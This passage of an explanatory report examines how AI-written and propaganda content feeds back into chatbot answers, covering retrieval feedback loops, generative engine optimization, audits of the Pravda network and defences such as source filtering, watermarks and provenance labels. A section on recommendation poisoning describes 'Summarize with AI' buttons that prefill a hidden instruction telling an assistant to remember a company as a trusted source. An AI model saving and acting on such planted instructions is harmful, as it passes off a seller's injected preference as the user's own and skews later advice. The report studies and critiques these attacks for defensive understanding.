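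Druck and Smith work at Graphite, the marketing agency that also produced the highest estimate of machine-written articles. Some of their questions came from Graphite's own prompt-tracking tool. The agency could benefit from the finding that brands can disappear from AI answers, because it gives companies a reason to pay for help. But the researchers published their raw data and left out several settings that had made collapse faster in early trials.

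In its largest tests, the study stopped a run once all the sampled answers had matched for four rounds in a row. This may have raised the collapse rate, because a stopped run had no chance to recover. The study also didn't measure whether answers became less accurate. Ten identical answers could all be good, and someone who asks only once would see no loss of variety. The harm is greater across many users, who could all receive the same list of people even though chance partly determined who was on it.

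### How the simulated loops differ from the web

In both retrieval simulations, the only new pages are the model's. Druck and Smith left out other new pages because they would have had to guess their number and quality. On the real web, people write about new events, such as a streamer becoming popular, a shop changing its prices or a journalist reporting something unexpected. A model that retrieves those pages has a source of variety that the simulations lack. This should matter less for questions whose answers rarely change, since old articles can stay relevant for years.

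The simulated pools are also tiny. Yu and colleagues ended with 30 pages per question, and Druck and Smith added at most about 30 articles to a small set of originals. Twenty new articles would barely change the mix of pages about a famous video game, but they could easily outnumber the existing guides to dehumidifiers for caravans. Retrieval loops are therefore most likely on obscure topics, where few people write and few readers would notice a mistake.

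People also choose which AI-written text to publish, and sometimes correct it, as the hair salon owner could with her opening hours. But a publisher who keeps the articles that get the most visits may favour popular claims over true ones. The main simulations leave out this selection, so they could overstate or understate the damage.

Human writers can also feed AI output back into AI systems in ways that detectors would miss. Druck and Smith give the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films and then writes an article about them in her own words. A company that filtered out all machine-written text would still train on ChatGPT's list, and an answer engine could cite it as a human recommendation.

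Feedback through retrieval can also act faster than model collapse. Model collapse requires a company to train a new model, while an answer engine can use a new article as soon as its search system finds it. Retrieval may also be easier to repair, for example by removing near-duplicates from search results. Druck and Smith say companies may already do this, and their simulations don't prove that such a collapse is happening in real products. Turgeman and Tirer note that generative models have kept improving dramatically despite training on web data. Researchers could look for collapse in a working answer engine by asking it the same questions every week for a year and checking whether its answers become more alike and whether the pages it cites were copied from its earlier answers.

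## Case reports: text written to influence machine readers

Companies and propagandists already publish text mainly for AI systems to read, and chatbots sometimes repeat it. Showing that the text caused the answer is much harder, and none of the reports below found that anyone bought something different because of it. A case report can establish that people use a tactic outside the laboratory, but it rarely shows how common the tactic is. Investigators look where they expect to find it, and several of those cited here campaign against manipulation or sell protection from it.

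### Marketing to answer engines

Generative engine optimization (GEO), or tailoring web content to answer engines, is now an ordinary part of marketing. Axios' *Nobody owns GEO* (2026) reports a survey of 1,115 communications professionals by Muck Rack, which sells software to people in that field. 73% called GEO at least somewhat important to their strategy, but 29% said nobody at their organisation was responsible for it. Miller's *AI Manipulation* (2026) counts more than 50 companies in the GEO business.

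Some of this work is harmless, such as adding headings to a page. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) quotes Hannah Perry of the British think tank Demos, who says the work also includes editing content on Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. Such edits are harder to defend, because readers and answer engines rely on those sites partly because they are independent of sellers.

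Another tactic is for a brand to promote AI-generated "best of" lists that rank it first. Allaham and Diakopoulos mention brands that do this, but their audit didn't test whether such lists change answers. If five dehumidifier makers each publish one list, no product gets more than one first place. But one maker could publish lists on five websites that look unrelated, and an answer engine may count its five first places as independent opinions.

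Companies also have trouble telling whether GEO works. Pagadala compared two commercial analytics platforms' estimates of monthly visits to the same new pages on a telecommunications company's website. One platform's estimates were between 7.5 and 27.1 times the other's. The platforms mostly agreed on which sections of the site were larger, so they may be good enough for rankings. But a company that switched platforms mid-campaign could see a large rise or fall in estimated visits even if actual visits hadn't changed.

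### Recommendation poisoning

Website owners can also try to influence what an assistant recommends weeks later, in conversations unrelated to the site. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes companies that do this with buttons labelled "Summarize with AI".

When a reader clicks such a button, her AI assistant opens with a request already filled in. The request is for a summary of the article, as she expects, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction to its memory, it may later treat it as her own preference. This can happen even when the article is entirely accurate.

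Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 different requests of this kind in links in email traffic. They came from 31 companies, all real businesses. Several promoted health or financial sites, and one promoted a security company. Free tools for adding the buttons probably explain why so many companies used similar instructions.

The researchers demonstrated the technique on an invented website, which the assistant then listed as a trusted source. They don't report how many people clicked a real button, how often an assistant saved the instruction or whether any later recommendation changed. Their story of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions after clicking such a button is hypothetical. They say success varied between assistants and over time, and some previously reported attacks on Microsoft's Copilot no longer worked.

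Microsoft sells both one of the affected assistants and the security software recommended in the report for finding these links, so it has competing interests. The 50 requests are good evidence that companies try to plant recommendations, but they provide little evidence of how often this works.

### The Pravda network

The best-known political case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) described about 150 sites in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, had traced them to a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, and NewsGuard counted 6.3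 million for 2025.

Hardly anyone reads the network's articles. One of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project therefore suspected that the network was writing for AI systems, and called this tactic "LLM grooming". The articles could reach a chatbot through its training data or through a web search.

The evidence of intent is mostly indirect. Low readership could also mean that a propaganda operation has failed to attract readers. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, told Russian officials in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI", but NewsGuard doesn't show that he runs the network. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* cites leaked Russian documents that describe a plan to shape what AI systems will later "know" about the war in Ukraine. If the documents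 are authentic, they are better evidence of intent, but they don't show whether the plan has worked.

### Two audits with very different results

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: an innocent question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a "malign" request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to a Pravda article containing a false claim.

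These percentages imply 151 false answers, so at least 95 did not link to the network. Some of the 95 may still have relied on it, since two of the chatbots don't cite sources. Others may have come from the Russian media that the network copies, or from the chatbot accepting the premise of a misleading question.

NewsGuard also had no baseline for what the chatbots would have said if the network didn't exist. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that in January 2026, 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims from the news in general more than 28% of the time. The comparison is loose, because the models were newer and Pravda sites may have spread some of those claims too, but much of the 33% might have occurred without the network. NewsGuard sells reliability ratings for news sites and data on false claims, so it benefits if AI companies take this problem seriously.

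Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less cause for alarm. In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok the same 13 questions, four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, and only four did both.

Whether a chatbot cited the network depended heavily on the topic:

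| Type of question | Answers | Answers that cited Pravda sites |
|---|---|---|
| Three about well-known claims, such as NATO forces fighting in Ukraine | 96 | 0 |
| Five based on NewsGuard's false claims | 160 | 14 (8.8%) |
| Five about details found only in Pravda stories, such as 13 weapons laboratories in Armenia | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

The researchers attribute the citations to data voids, which are topics with few reliable pages. A chatbot that searches for a supposed weapons laboratory in Armenia may find little except the page where the false claim first appeared.

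Among the chatbots, Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that cited the Pravda network. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but never cited the network. Citations therefore don't reliably show where false answers come from.

### How the questions produce the gap

Most of the gap between 33% and 5% probably comes from how the questions were worded. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts assumed the claim was true or tried to elicit misinformation, while Alyukov and colleagues asked only neutral yes-or-no questions. For example, NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. He hadn't, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), lists no answer to that question that cited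 a Pravda site.

A third audit shows how much the wording of questions can matter. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, examined 300 answers from four chatbots to questions about the war in Ukraine for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which campaigns against extremism and disinformation. The chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to malicious ones. The overall figure, 18%, therefore depends on the mix of questions. Only two links in the audit led to the Pravda network.

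Different scoring rules add to the gap between the two results. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with a warning to be cautious, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. NewsGuard also tested six more chatbots and doesn't report results for each one.

NewsGuard's leading questions resemble those of someone who already believes the false story, and its malign requests test whether a propagandist could use the chatbot as a writing tool. Neutral questions are closer to what a curious person might ask. Neither audit shows how often people ask chatbots about such claims.

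The data-void explanation is convincing, but it doesn't rule out manipulation. Propagandists who invent a story create a topic with no reliable coverage, so their pages will be the only ones on it until a journalist notices. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the Pravda network copies pro-Kremlin material of every kind, whereas a campaign to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure claims. That is a fair point about intent, but a network that copies everything will also fill data voids, even if its operators don't intend it to.

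### Tests in 2026

NewsGuard returned to the subject in April 2026 with a test of Claude. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reports that the chatbot repeated pro-Kremlin claims in 3 of 20 answers to innocent and leading questions, each time citing Russian state-affiliated media. In seven earlier audits, it had cited such media in 4% of answers to similar questions. If the true rate were still 4%, the probability of three or more cases in 20 would be about 4%. But the 20 questions covered only ten claims, and errors on two questions about the same claim are likely to occur together, which makes a chance result more plausible.

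One of the three cases shows how a false claim can be attributed to a respectable source. Someone made a video that carried the logo of the French magazine Le Point and claimed that 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. A Pravda site presented this as Le Point's reporting, though Le Point had never published the story, and Claude repeated it with a link to the Pravda site. In July, Meta AI also attributed the story to Le Point and didn't mention the lack of official confirmation until the sixth paragraph of its answer.

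NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that second example in a broader test with NewsGuard. Six chatbots answered 30 neutral or leading questions based on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

NPR also compared chatbots with ordinary search engines, which the earlier audits had not done. Chatbots left a false story completely unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries above search results did so more often, and Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the stories they covered. A reader worried about propaganda would therefore gain nothing by switching from a chatbot to a search engine, at least for questions like these.

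Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context. Microsoft no longer shows AI summaries for the failed questions that NPR sent it. A retest with the same questions would therefore make Bing look better without showing how it handles new false stories.

Demos studied a different Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which poses as a human rights group and is under US and EU sanctions. The researchers put 50 claims from the group's articles to five models in three languages. Of the 3,000 answers, 16.6% served the operation's aims by endorsing the claim or treating it as part of a legitimate debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without warning about the source, and 52% rejected or debunked the claim.

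The claims were lurid, including one that Ukraine was using dead soldiers' bodies in meat products. Few reliable outlets would have covered such claims, so these results also fit the data-void explanation. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that the model tested was available only to developers and had since been retired.

Miller, who led the research, argues that the operation borrowed the methods of commercial GEO. The researchers found its material at 437 different links, which made one source look like many, much as the maker did with its five "best of" lists. They also found that 98% of the pages they checked let AI crawlers take unlimited text, but this is weaker evidence because ordinary sites that want search traffic often do the same.

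| Source | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | Innocent, leading and malign | 33.6% of 450 answers repeated a false claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Neutral | 5% of 416 answers supported a false claim |
| Maristany de las Casas, 2025 | Neutral, biased and malicious | 18% of 300 answers cited Russian state-linked sources |
| Marchl and colleagues, April 2026 | Innocent and leading, Claude only | 15% of 20 answers repeated a pro-Kremlin claim |
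| Miller, 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned group | 16.6% of 3,000 answers served the group's aims |
| NPR, July 2026 | Neutral and leading | About 75% of 180 answers debunked the claim |

The table can't show whether chatbots have improved, because no two rows use the same questions, models and scoring.

### Source filtering

Blocking known propaganda sites is the simplest defence, but chatbots can still cite the same material from other sites. The Decoder reported that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 but then cited the network's posts on the Russian social media platform VK. In the ISD audit, ChatGPT cited an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that an Azerbaijani website had reposted. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in the notes that X users add to posts and in Wikipedia articles, and an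 AI company is unlikely to block Wikipedia.

A filter that blocks pages by source doesn't check whether their claims are true. Blocking RT, for example, would have removed both the accurate and the false claims in one article that Claude cited. The article correctly reported that 45 Ukrainian men had drowned or otherwise died crossing a river to Hungary, but it gave a false figure for Ukrainian military deaths.

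Developers can also filter training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers removed sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from its training data. A chatbot built on the model could still find those sites through a web search.

None of these cases measures how much filtering helps. A test would need to put the same questions to the same chatbot with the filter on and off, and count false answers as well as links. Removing only the links could leave readers worse off if the chatbot kept repeating a false claim without showing where it came from.

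### Provenance labels, watermarks and human verification

Other defences try to establish who or what made a text. C2PA is an industry standard for attaching a signed record to a file. The record can state who made the file and with what tools. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the record and that nobody has changed the file since, but it doesn't show that the content is true.

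Such a label could have helped expose the fake Le Point video if Le Point were known to sign all its videos, because software could then detect that this one had no valid signature. Otherwise, a missing signature means little, since most genuine videos online have none either. Labels help less with articles, because anyone can copy the text to a new page without the signed record.

A watermark for text is a statistical pattern that a model adds as it writes. In a simple design, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves, and the model slightly favours one half. Ordinary text uses favoured words about half the time. In 200 words, that gives about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of:

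√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7

A text with 140 favoured words is more than five standard deviations above the average, so it almost certainly came from a model that uses that key. But a text without the pattern could come from a person, from a model without a watermark, or from someone who reworded watermarked text. Propagandists can choose a model that doesn't add a watermark. AI text detectors work without the cooperation of the model's maker, but they make more mistakes than watermark checks.

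Human verification, such as an identity check when someone opens an account, can show that a person was present at that moment, but not that they wrote what the account later posts. They can paste in a model's text or hand the account to an agent.

All three would miss much of the manipulation described here. The companies in Microsoft's report are real businesses with real staff, and the Pravda network mostly copies articles from other outlets, many of which people may have written. Labels that accurately showed this would not stop either tactic.

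None of the audits above tested whether labels change which pages a chatbot cites. The closest evidence is the experiment on literary style, in which AI judges chose machine-written text more often when it was falsely labeled as human-written. Labels that are easy to fake could therefore help manipulators.

### Filling data voids and protecting memory

Better evidence supports publishing reliable information on neglected topics. According to NPR, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools give inaccurate answers more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers once the articles are in the training data. But that process takes time, and a false story can do most of its damage in the first few days.

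Marc Faddoul of the nonprofit AI Forensics told Marchl and colleagues that news articles exposing the Pravda network may push its sites up in search results, because search engines treat links as a sign of importance. Reporters can reduce this risk by naming a site without linking to it.

Recommendation poisoning works by changing an assistant's memory, so more reliable pages wouldn't stop it. An assistant could treat any request that arrives through a link as coming from the website and ask the user before saving anything. Microsoft says Copilot separates users' instructions from outside content, filters known attacks and lets people view and delete saved memories. The company doesn't publish a success rate for these measures, so customers can't tell how many planted recommendations still get through.
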